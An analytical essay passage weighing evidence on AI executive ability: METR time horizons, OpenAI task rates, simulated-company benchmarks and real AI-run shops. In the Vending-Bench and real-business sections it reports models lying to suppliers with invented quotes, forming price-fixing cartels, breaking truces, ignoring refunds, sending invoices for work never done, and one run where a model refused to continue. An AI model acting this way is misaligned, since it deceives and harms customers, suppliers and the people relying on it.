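METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than its old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

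Ten days later, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot of another kind of measurement, of people working with AI. Each participant spent eight hours making a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight. Working together is closer to how people use AI on long projects, but the pilot compared two models on a single day's work.

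### What a sixteen-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how long a person would take to do the task, not how long a system can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent could run for weeks on a thousand one-hour mathematics problems without having a long horizon, because METR would count this as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's long tasks are ones that people can't easily split into independent pieces, such as debugging a complex program in which each fix reveals another bug.

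A system's chance of success varies widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. Of the tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons also vary between fields. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a system has a 16-hour horizon in software, a horizon 100 times shorter in another field would be about ten minutes. In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether a system will complete it, so a horizon of any length would be of little use to an employer. Nguyen and Fithian mention METR's own results for video understanding and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found the same weak relationship across a broad range of work tasks.

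The people METR times are new to the task, and someone who knew the project might finish much sooner. The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences from real tasks, which includes automatic scoring, the absence of other agents to cooperate or compete with, and few limits on resources. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, but that goes too far, since a system that fails at tidy software tasks is unlikely to do better at untidy ones.

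Finally, a time horizon measures how long the work takes and leaves out the wait for its result. A manager may choose a warehouse site in a working day, well within a 16-hour horizon, but learn only after several years of trading whether the choice was good. Short tasks can therefore produce the slow evidence in premise 3, and a longer horizon would not make that evidence arrive sooner.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

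OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete, on their own, the tasks that the company's researchers give them. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

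METR's formula can be used to compare the results roughly. If the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The 80% horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16 because the slope became shallower. Each doubling of task length halved the odds of success in March but reduced them by only 37% in October. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, but the change is a reason not to treat the slope as constant.

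In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the time horizon at 80% success is 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam takes the gap as proof that the famous charts mislead people about real work.

Some of the gap probably comes from measuring tasks in different people's hours. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the programmers METR uses to time its tasks, so one hour of an OpenAI researcher's work could equal several of METR's hours. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, which untidy tasks could explain. His comparison also uses horizons predicted from a general index of capability, because METR had not tested the newest models on tasks long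 enough to check those predictions.

The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching them and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. At October's slope, a task would have to be 39 times longer for success to fall from 79% to 25%, though monitoring jobs may also be shorter on average. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

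Few of these tasks resembled management. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents took on more of every stage of research between January and August, but still rarely did high-level planning. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of the six models tried on real tasks from Epoch AI met the institute's standard for an employee.

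### Extrapolating to months and years

The worked example extended one system's curve to longer tasks, but forecasters more often extend the trend in horizons to later systems. A working year is about seven doublings beyond 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a working year in January 2028 if it doubles every 89 days, in November 2028 if it doubles every 131 days, and in February 2030 if it doubles every 196 days. An 80% success rate on year-long tasks would come later, by two more doublings if the odds of success halve each time task length doubles.

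There is good evidence for this. The trend has lasted since 2019, an exponential fits it much better than a straight line, and Cotra's experience suggests that even well-informed people guess too low. Progress may also be speeding up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found in Anthropic's internal data that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but cautioned that the index behind the figure covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the improvement.

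Other readings of the trend are less dramatic. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of computing budgets. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, suggests that the acceleration in 2024 may come from how researchers measure progress. They design benchmarks with current models in mind, so two measures can accelerate together without confirming each other.

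Another argument for extrapolation is that long tasks consist of short ones. A one-year AGI is supposed to beat people at basically everything because most projects break up into pieces that take less than a year. Similarly, a system that can do any week's work might be able to do a year's work one week at a time.

But the pieces depend on one another. If each of fifty weekly pieces has a 98% chance of success and any failure ruins the project, the whole succeeds only 36% of the time. If somebody catches and repairs half the failures, the figure rises to 61%. Checking helps a lot, but someone has to do the executive work of dividing up the project, checking the pieces, and noticing in month four that the division was wrong. METR also excludes jobs that people can split trivially, so the argument works best for jobs that METR would not count as long.

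There is little evidence about year-long tasks. The longest tasks in the 228-task suite take about 30 hours, and a working year is 67 times as long. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the relation between length and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks. It could become steeper or flatter, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. Human baselines are already scarce for eight-hour tasks and would be very expensive for year-long ones.

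In July 2026, METR introduced a measure based on money, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget above which a person achieves the same improvement more cheaply than an AI agent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models could spend up to $10,000 per run in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. This fit a pattern METR had seen before, in which agents are often quicker at cheap, simple tasks but fall behind as budgets grow. Newer models may do better, but in this trial more resources did not make agents that were good at short tasks good at long ones.

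A month-long or year-long project also involves other people, and a tester has to decide how they behave. Suppose that METR timed people developing a new product. In a real firm, a manager would reject half the plan partway through and ask for something cheaper. If the tester writes the manager's comments in advance, many of them won't fit what a participant has done. If a real manager gives them, the result depends partly on that manager, and a good one could help a weak system succeed. The length of the task also becomes unclear, because the manager's hours went into it too. Ngo's framework extends to teams by defining a (t,n)-AGI as a system that beats n experts working together for time t. This settles whose hours count, but it leaves open how the manager should respond to a participant's work.

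Extending the trend to software tasks of a few weeks seems reasonable, since they resemble the tasks METR has measured. Extending it to a year of running a business means assuming that the work stays similar when the goals, colleagues and feedback all change. Simulated companies, such as the one in CEO-Bench, avoid part of this difficulty by building the feedback into the program.

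## Executive work in simulated companies

Premise 3 is about tasks where evidence of success is slow and noisy, and executive tasks are its main example. A woman who owns four gyms, for instance, might be wondering whether to cut the membership fee. Nobody has set her a goal, so she has to decide whether she wants more members, more profit this year or a business she can sell in five years. She can't see what she most needs to know, such as how many members are about to leave. If she cuts the fee, her income falls at once, while new members arrive over several months and crowd the changing rooms, which may drive out some existing members. A rival gym may also cut its fee.

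A GDPval task involves very little hidden information, delay or competition, but a simulated company can include all three and produce several years of accounts within a day. Testers can also restore the same company for every candidate, which they cannot do with a real one, and run it many times to average out luck. If such simulations measured executive skill, premise 3 would fail, because the evidence would be quick to collect and as precise as the tester's budget allowed.

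### How CEO-Bench works

In June 2026, researchers at Princeton University released CEO-Bench, in which an AI agent runs a fictional software company called NovaMind for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the cash the company holds at the end. If the balance drops below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends.

The agent works by writing short programs. It has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. It can use the tools to set prices, buy advertising, start research projects, negotiate with large customers and post on a simulated social network. The market has 26 customer groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a private budget and private standards, which the agent has to infer from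 sales, cancellations and complaints.

A customer buys a plan if the price is within budget and the product seems at least as good as the customer requires at that price. The required quality rises with the price, so a small price increase can lose a customer who could easily afford it. Outages, slow support and advertisements inside the product make it seem worse. Unhappy customers damage the company's reputation, and the damage spreads to related groups.

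The agent can pay to improve the product for a particular group. If it spends x dollars a day, the daily gain in quality is proportional to

ln(1 + x/5,000).

Raising the spending from $5,000 to $10,000 a day therefore increases the gain by only 58%. A competitor also reacts. Each time it launches something new, customers' expectations rise by the larger of a preset random amount and 20% to 50% of the agent's general improvements that the competitor has not yet matched.

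The company pays its costs immediately, but customers pay only on billing days, and research takes days or weeks to finish. In Claude Fable 5's best run, the balance had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30. The run might have looked like a failure at that point, but the company finished with $12.6 million.

### Models against a simple rule

That was the best result of any model. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run ended with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8's with $2.4 million. No other model finished above the starting $1 million, and some of the leading models' other runs ended in bankruptcy. A simple fixed-rule strategy that uses no language model finished with $15.8 million. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer than any of these models and may well do better.

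The researchers estimate that a company could finish with as much as $2.2 billion. They assume that it wins and keeps customers in all 26 groups at the highest prices they would accept, which brings in $6.69 billion. After $2.16 billion in costs, about $4.53 billion remains, and they multiply this by 0.49 to allow for slow negotiations, unresolved complaints and similar problems. Nobody has demonstrated a strategy that earns close to this much. Fable 5's best run reached 0.6% of the estimate, though this percentage is imprecise because the 0.49 is a judgement.

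The comparison with the rule-based strategy reflects worse on the models. The strategy charges $12, $25 and $55 for its three plans and targets a single customer group, spending $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and $750 a day on advertising to it. It stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. But the researchers chose this strategy by trying 24 combinations of prices, targets and budgets, each for the full 500 days, which is an advantage that the models did not have and a real founder would not have. The trials also used the same simulator and the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws, as the models' runs.

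The strategy also advertises on the most productive channel for its customers, which it looks up in the simulator's own table. The models have to work this out from sales records. In the first round of tests, most of them put a smaller share of their advertising money into the best of the five channels than the 20% or so that an agent choosing at random would.

A fairer comparison would tune the rules on some seeds and test them on others, without access to the table. The strategy might earn much less in that test, but its original result still shows that a dull plan, applied consistently, could have earned more in this market than any of the models did.

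### The best of three runs

The researchers ran each model three times, all on the same seed, and their headline figures come from the best run. This favors models whose results vary widely. If a model's final cash is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10 million, it averages $5 million per run, but the best of three runs averages $7.5 million. In an earlier version of the results, which The Decoder reported, GPT-5.5 finished its best run with $21.3 million but went bankrupt in the other two, for an average of $7.1 million.

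The earlier version also reported best runs of $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $47.15 million for Fable 5. Both models beat the rule-based strategy, as did GPT-5.5. No model beats it in the current version, although the strategy's result has not changed. Opus 4.8's headline score has fallen by a factor of more than eleven, with no change to the model. Whatever the cause, a score that can move this far is not a sound basis for choosing who runs a company. Fable 5's early result was also partly the work of Opus 4.8, which handled some of the requests. In another run, Fable 5 refused to continue.

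More runs would help, and they are cheap. Opus 4.8's best run in the first version cost $213 in usage fees. At that price, a hundred runs, each on a different seed, would cost about $21,000 per model and make the average nearly six times as precise as three runs do. Using different seeds would also show whether a strategy works only against one sequence of rival launches and economic cycles.

The results include no human managers, so nobody knows whether $12.6 million reflects good or poor management. A simulated company is one of the few settings where a proper human baseline for executive work would be affordable. Opus 4.8 took about 11 turns per simulated week, or about 770 in total. If a manager needed five minutes for each turn, the whole test would take about 64 hours. At $200 an hour, testing fifty managers would cost roughly $640,000.

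The researchers also tried a 50-day version and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period. In the first round of tests, only GPT-5.5 made a profit. Most models struggled to coordinate prices, advertising and product quality even over seven weeks, so the length of the simulation does not fully explain the difficulty. The harness also affected performance, with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol taking fewer turns and earning less in their makers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, than in the researchers' minimal harness.

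To find out why some models did better, the researchers compared specific skills. Every week, the agent had to forecast its cash balance four weeks ahead, and in the first round the stronger models made smaller errors. This is good evidence of a useful skill, because the agent could check each forecast against the accounts. Other measures were cruder. The researchers measured adaptation by how soon the word "competitor" appeared in an agent's files after a rival's first improvement. They measured planning by how often the agent wrote "if", although an agent can use the word often without having a plan.

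### A vending machine, a contractor and four online shops

Vending-Bench, from the testing company Andon Labs, is older and simpler than CEO-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and deals with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the average final balance over five runs. Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700, and its balance grew fairly steadily once it had found workable suppliers and products. CEO-Bench is harder partly because an agent may have to invest for weeks before it knows whether the investment was sensible.

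Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy could earn $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in the year. Epoch AI concludes that even the top models capture only a small fraction of skilled human performance, but no person has earned the $63,000. The original Vending-Bench did have a human baseline, of $844.05, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93, according to The Decoder. The two versions differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but how models appear to compare with people depends on which reference is used. Fable 5 earns 9% of the calculated figure, while the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 2.6 times the human baseline.

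Agents in the original Vending-Bench sometimes fell into repetitive loops or made legal threats. More recent models are better organised but less honest. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 told a supplier about a lower quote it had invented from a competitor. The model also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. In other simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

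Andon Labs also has a version in which several models run competing vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had a higher average balance, $11,182, than GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals and paid customers $8.54 over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring customers' refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty.

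This reasoning may well have been correct in the simulation. A real company that ignored every refund request would eventually face chargebacks from its customers' banks, and members of a real cartel might be prosecuted. Where the programmers have left out such consequences, this conduct counts as good management under a score that measures only money.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents learn from being cheated. The agent runs a startup for a simulated year with $200,000, choosing contracts from a marketplace and assigning employees to them. About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work grows until the deadline is almost impossible to meet, and a missed deadline costs the company 35% of the advertised fee. The agent can see only its last 20 turns, so it has to write down which clients to avoid.

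Two-thirds of the runs contained no blacklist of dishonest clients, and half of the 12 models accepted work from such clients more often than they would have by chance. These clients caused 47% of bankruptcies, according to He and colleagues. Their results are averages over three seeds, which makes them easier to interpret than CEO-Bench's. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average and the Chinese model GLM-5 with $1.21 million, while seven models ended the year with less than they started with.

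Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the Chinese company Alibaba, built *E-Commerce Bench* with real data on 6,886 products and 576 suppliers from the company's shopping sites. An agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year. Every action takes time. Checking a balance uses 10 minutes of a ten-hour day, and opening a shop uses an hour. About a quarter of the suppliers turn out to be fraudulent.

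GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of the 18 models, finishing the year with an average of ¥1,431,425, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but made only a middling profit. In 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, Fan and colleagues found no clear sign that 16 of the models negotiated lower prices as the year went on. One of the exceptions was Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max-Preview.

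| Benchmark | Business | Starting money | Runs per model | A leading model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | Software subscriptions, 500 days | $1 million | 3 | $12.6 million (Claude Fable 5, best run) |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Vending machine, one year | $500 | 5 | About $5,700 (Claude Fable 5, average) |
| YC-Bench | Contract work, one year | $200,000 | 3 | $1.27 million (Claude Opus 4.6, average) |
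| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online shops, one year | ¥100,000 | 5 | ¥1.43 million (GPT-5.6 Sol, average) |

The four simulations seem to rank models in different orders, which suggests that they don't all measure one executive skill. The evidence is thin, because few models have taken all four tests. Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench beat GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Fable 5 earned less than GPT-5.6 Sol in E-Commerce Bench. GLM-5 came second in YC-Bench, while its successor, GLM 5.1, went bankrupt in all three of its early CEO-Bench runs.

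### A theory of business, written as a program

The designers of a simulated company have to decide how its customers, rivals and suppliers behave. CEO-Bench's purchasing rule draws on a 1978 economic model by Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen, in which customers trade price against quality. The extra weight it gives to bad experiences comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on loss aversion. Both theories are respected, but the designers also have to choose numerical values for the simulation, and those values can determine which strategy wins.

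Suppose NovaMind can make a $4 million improvement that would bring in $10 million if rivals ignored it. If rivals cancel out 35% of the gain, the midpoint of CEO-Bench's range, the improvement brings in $6.5 million, a profit of $2.5 million. If they cancel out 70%, it brings in $3 million, a loss of $1 million. A bold agent would therefore beat a cautious one in a simulator that used 35% and lose to the same cautious agent in one that used 70%.

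The Princeton researchers found that removing the competitor made the task much easier, and they suggest adjusting its strength to tune the difficulty. This is useful for keeping a benchmark hard, but the score would be evidence about running a software company only if the competitor were about as strong as real ones, which differ from market to market.

The benchmarks leave out some parts of the job. CEO-Bench omits fundraising, security and legal compliance, and represents the product only by measures of quality. It gives Steve Jobs as an example of the ability it is meant to measure. In 1997, when Apple was close to bankruptcy, he cut its range to four kinds of computer. An agent in CEO-Bench can choose which customers to serve, but it cannot decide what to make. In YC-Bench, the agent cannot hire or dismiss anyone. All four benchmarks also score the final balance or assets, so the agent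 is given the purpose of the business, which the gym owner had to decide for herself.

Alibaba's records make the products and costs in E-Commerce Bench more believable than invented ones. The records are less useful for predicting what would happen if a shop did something unusual, because they show how customers responded to what sellers actually did. A demand model has to estimate how customers would respond to anything else.

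A high score therefore shows that an agent is good at business as the simulator's designers understand it. To test whether it shows more, researchers could give the simulation to managers with known track records and see whether the successful ones score higher. They could also put high-scoring and low-scoring agents in charge of similar real firms and compare the results. Both methods depend on results from real companies, so simulation does not refute premise 3.

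One defence of the newer simulators is that their fixed rules are hard to exploit through persuasion. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers, and an agent may win better terms with promises that no real supplier would believe. CEO-Bench uses fixed rules partly for this reason. In E-Commerce Bench, a language model writes the suppliers' messages, but a separate program decides every price and whether to accept an offer, so an agent cannot profit by persuading the language model.

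Simulating a company with fixed rules makes the score more trustworthy but the test somewhat less realistic. Persuading people is a large part of a chief executive's work, but a supplier that follows fixed bargaining rules will treat a tactful negotiator and a rude one alike if they make the same offers. A model can also learn the rules. YC-Bench and E-Commerce Bench are open source, so a developer could train a model on thousands of simulated years, and the model might become excellent at exploiting one demand formula.

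Another defence is that a low score is more informative than a high one, as in tests of underlying abilities. A model that bankrupts a simulated company with no lawsuits or resignations is presumably not ready for a real company that has both. This argument is persuasive if competent people succeed at the same simulation. But a capable manager could fail because the interface is awkward or because the simulator penalises a policy that works in real markets. In the original Vending-Bench, the human baseline was less than half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average, even though people can run vending machines.

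The most informative failures are decisions that would be mistakes however customers and rivals behaved, such as accepting a fifth job from a client who has sabotaged the previous four. Such a failure is a good reason not to let an agent run a company, at least until its note-taking is fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol's fourteenfold return is harder to interpret because it depends on how Alibaba's program models shoppers and suppliers. It would be much stronger evidence of business ability if agents that did well in those simulated shops also did well in real ones.

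## Executive work in real companies: telling skill from luck

The obvious way to check an agent that does well in a simulated shop is to give it a real one. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a similar test: give an AI system $100,000 and see whether it can turn the money into $1 million by thinking of a product, finding a manufacturer and selling the product online. In his book *The Coming Wave*, he allows the system a few months. According to *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (Shin, 2023), Suleyman called this a "modern Turing test" and expected a system to pass it within two years.

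The test covers much of what executives do. The amistrongeryet Substack post *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* lists some of the difficulties: picking a good idea, knowing when to change course, hiring, avoiding fraud, and keeping track of everything that has happened since the business began.

Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023) doubts that product development is a good general measure of capability, since many capable people would be bad at it. That matters less if the question is only about executive work. A reader's comment on the post raises the more serious problem of luck. Almost all novelty gifts fail, but occasionally one makes a fortune. Suppose that one launch in 50 multiplies its money tenfold through luck alone. A company that enters 100 agents then has an 87% chance of at least one success, however bad the agents are. Another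 reader, Kenny Easwaran, had in mind a system that could pass "reliably", which would be much better evidence, because luck alone would produce two successes in two attempts only once in 2,500 times.

### A fridge, a shop and fifteen websites

Anthropic and Andon Labs began with a much smaller business. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, using a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, but didn't tell Claudius this.

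The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. These were clearly mistakes, even without several years of accounts. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

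For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It gave Claudius access to customer records, a web browser and what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). One of the most effective changes was telling Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

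Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and ruled on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive. This is hard to confirm because the models, tools and instructions changed during the same phase.

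The agents still needed a lot of human help to move goods and get out of trouble. They were ready to fix a price for onions they would buy months later, until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. In a separate trial at the Wall Street Journal, reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

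The office vending business continued into 2026. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Andon Labs also had machines at OpenAI and xAI. In January, Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, still gave running a vending machine profitably as an example of what Claude Opus 4.5 could not do. By June, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could do much better than the agent at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him but includes no financial accounts, and Andon Labs has since begun to offer its software to other businesses. He may well be right about vending machines, which he considers the easiest case.

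Running a whole shop has been harder. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, in charge of stock, prices and staff. Luna received $100,000, and the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that they were less interested in retail profits than in finding out what an agent cannot handle. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), after five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, the AI had cost about the same, and a little over $60,000 was left. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported that the shop was "down $62,000" after four months, but that figure may be the money left rather than the money lost.

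Even the size of the loss is unclear. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. If Luna's account had covered both the rent and the AI bill, it would have had $62,500 left before paying for any wages or stock. Andon Labs formally employs the staff, so it presumably covers some costs separately, in which case the account balance understates the loss.

Luna also has a lot of help. In an interview with Sherwood News, it named people at Andon Labs who approve some of its actions and said that major decisions, such as changing the opening hours, need a sign-off. According to etailment, Andon Labs has stepped in several times because Luna overlooked employment law. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the policy it had written. Slashdot quotes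 a clerk who feels that he is almost running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist, and he may deserve much of the credit if the shop ever makes a profit.

Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs while first stocking the café, which has no stove. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the first two weeks, when many of the customers may have come out of curiosity about the AI manager.

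Other trials lasted only days. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours, $350 and a working iPhone app with 61 users. It gained five users and no revenue, and the testers put the loss at $447. The same model had multiplied its money fourteenfold in Alibaba's simulated shops, but a day with an unfamiliar app is hardly comparable to a simulated year. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models had 72 hours and $300 each, and none earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and the testers immediately cancelled them. Muse did nothing for over 40 hours in a row.

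At the end of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money over 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503. Astra came first with an average loss of $89, having sold nothing and spent little. An agent that did nothing would have lost no money and ranked higher. Seventy-seven hours is long enough to spend money on advertising but probably too short to build a customer base, so the ranking mostly favored models that spent little.

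### How much depends on the chief executive

If Andon Market had doubled its money, the credit might have belonged to Luna, the location, the clerk or a sunny summer. Researchers have had the same problem with human executives for over fifty years. The "CEO effect" is the share of the variation in company performance associated with the person in charge. Researchers usually estimate it by variance decomposition, which divides the variation in results among its possible sources.

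Imagine two firms, each of which has had two chiefs who served for two years. Their yearly profits, as a percentage of assets, were:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A, first chief | 10 | 14 |
| Firm A, second chief | 16 | 20 |
| Firm B, first chief | 2 | 6 |
| Firm B, second chief | 4 | 8 |

The average of all eight results is 10. Squaring each result's distance from this average and adding the squares gives a total variation of 272. Firm A averages 15 and Firm B averages 5, so if every year had matched its firm's average, the total would have been 8 × 5² = 200. Differences between the firms therefore account for 200/272, or 74%. Each chief's average is 3 points from the firm's average in Firm A and 1 point from it in Firm B. This adds 4 × 3² + 4 × 1² = 40, so differences between chiefs within each firm account for 15%. The remaining 32 is variation between years under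 the same chief.

Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor published the classic estimate of how much leaders affect company performance in 1972, using 167 large American corporations over 20 years. After accounting for differences between years, industries and companies, they attributed 14.5% of the variation in profit margins to changes of leadership, and about 7% of the variation in sales and in earnings. Their method can hide good leadership, because if an excellent leader stays for all 20 years, that leader's effect is counted as the company's. Some readers still concluded from the results that leaders hardly matter.

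Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar (2003) separated the effects of executives from those of their firms by following about 500 executives, including finance chiefs and other senior managers, who moved between firms in a sample of about 600. If results improve when an executive arrives, and improve again at that person's next firm, the executive probably contributed. Adding the individual executives to the statistical model raised the share of variation in return on assets that it explained from about 72% to 77%. But boards choose when to replace people, so a new chief may arrive just as the firm was going to recover anyway. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce (2013) looked at departures that boards had not chosen, such as deaths, and found no unusually large changes in company policy afterwards.

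Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that much of the measured CEO effect is luck. Two chiefs' averages will differ because they served in different years, even if neither has any influence. In the example above, eight results allow seven independent comparisons, two of which are between chiefs of the same firm. If every result were pure chance, the calculation would attribute 2/7 of the variation to the chiefs on average, or 29%, almost twice the 15% in the example. Longer terms reduce the problem. With many firms and two chiefs per firm, each serving for five years, the calculation would attribute about 10% of purely random variation to the chiefs.

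Fitza compared data on large American companies with simulated data in which chief executives had no influence. Much of their apparent effect also appeared in the simulated data, and he estimated the part that chance could not explain at about 5%. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that his method was flawed. They used a multilevel model, which estimates how much chief executives differ after allowing for chance differences in their averages, and found an effect much larger than chance could produce. Fitza answered in the same journal that the effect was still mostly chance.

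More recent evidence supports the view that chief executives matter, though it does not give a share of variance. Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon (2020) found that Danish firms became less profitable when their chief executive was hospitalised, but found no similar effect for other senior managers. This is more convincing than a variance decomposition because an illness seldom has much to do with the firm's prospects. But the study compares having the usual chief executive with temporarily doing without one, whereas a test of an AI executive has to show whether one chief executive is as good as another.

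### How many years of results

Some assumed figures show how long it would take to tell a better chief executive from an ordinary one. Suppose that a firm's yearly return has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points for reasons outside the chief executive's control. Suppose also that a better chief executive adds 5 percentage points a year, and that the tester knows exactly what the firm would have earned on average under an ordinary one.

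A firm-year is the result of one firm for one year. Averaging N independent firm-years reduces the random variation from 30 points to 30/√N. To limit the risk of mistaking an ordinary chief for a better one to 5%, the tester must require an average at least 1.645 times this amount above the benchmark. For a better chief to pass 80% of the time, the true advantage must exceed that threshold by another 0.842 times the same amount. Adding the two multiples gives

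5 = 2.49 × 30/√N,

so √N is 14.9 and N is about 222. The tester would have to watch one firm for 222 years, or 222 independent firms for one year.

In practice, nobody knows the benchmark exactly. If the tester estimates it from human-run firms, chance also affects those firms' average, which doubles the requirement to about 445 firm-years on each side.

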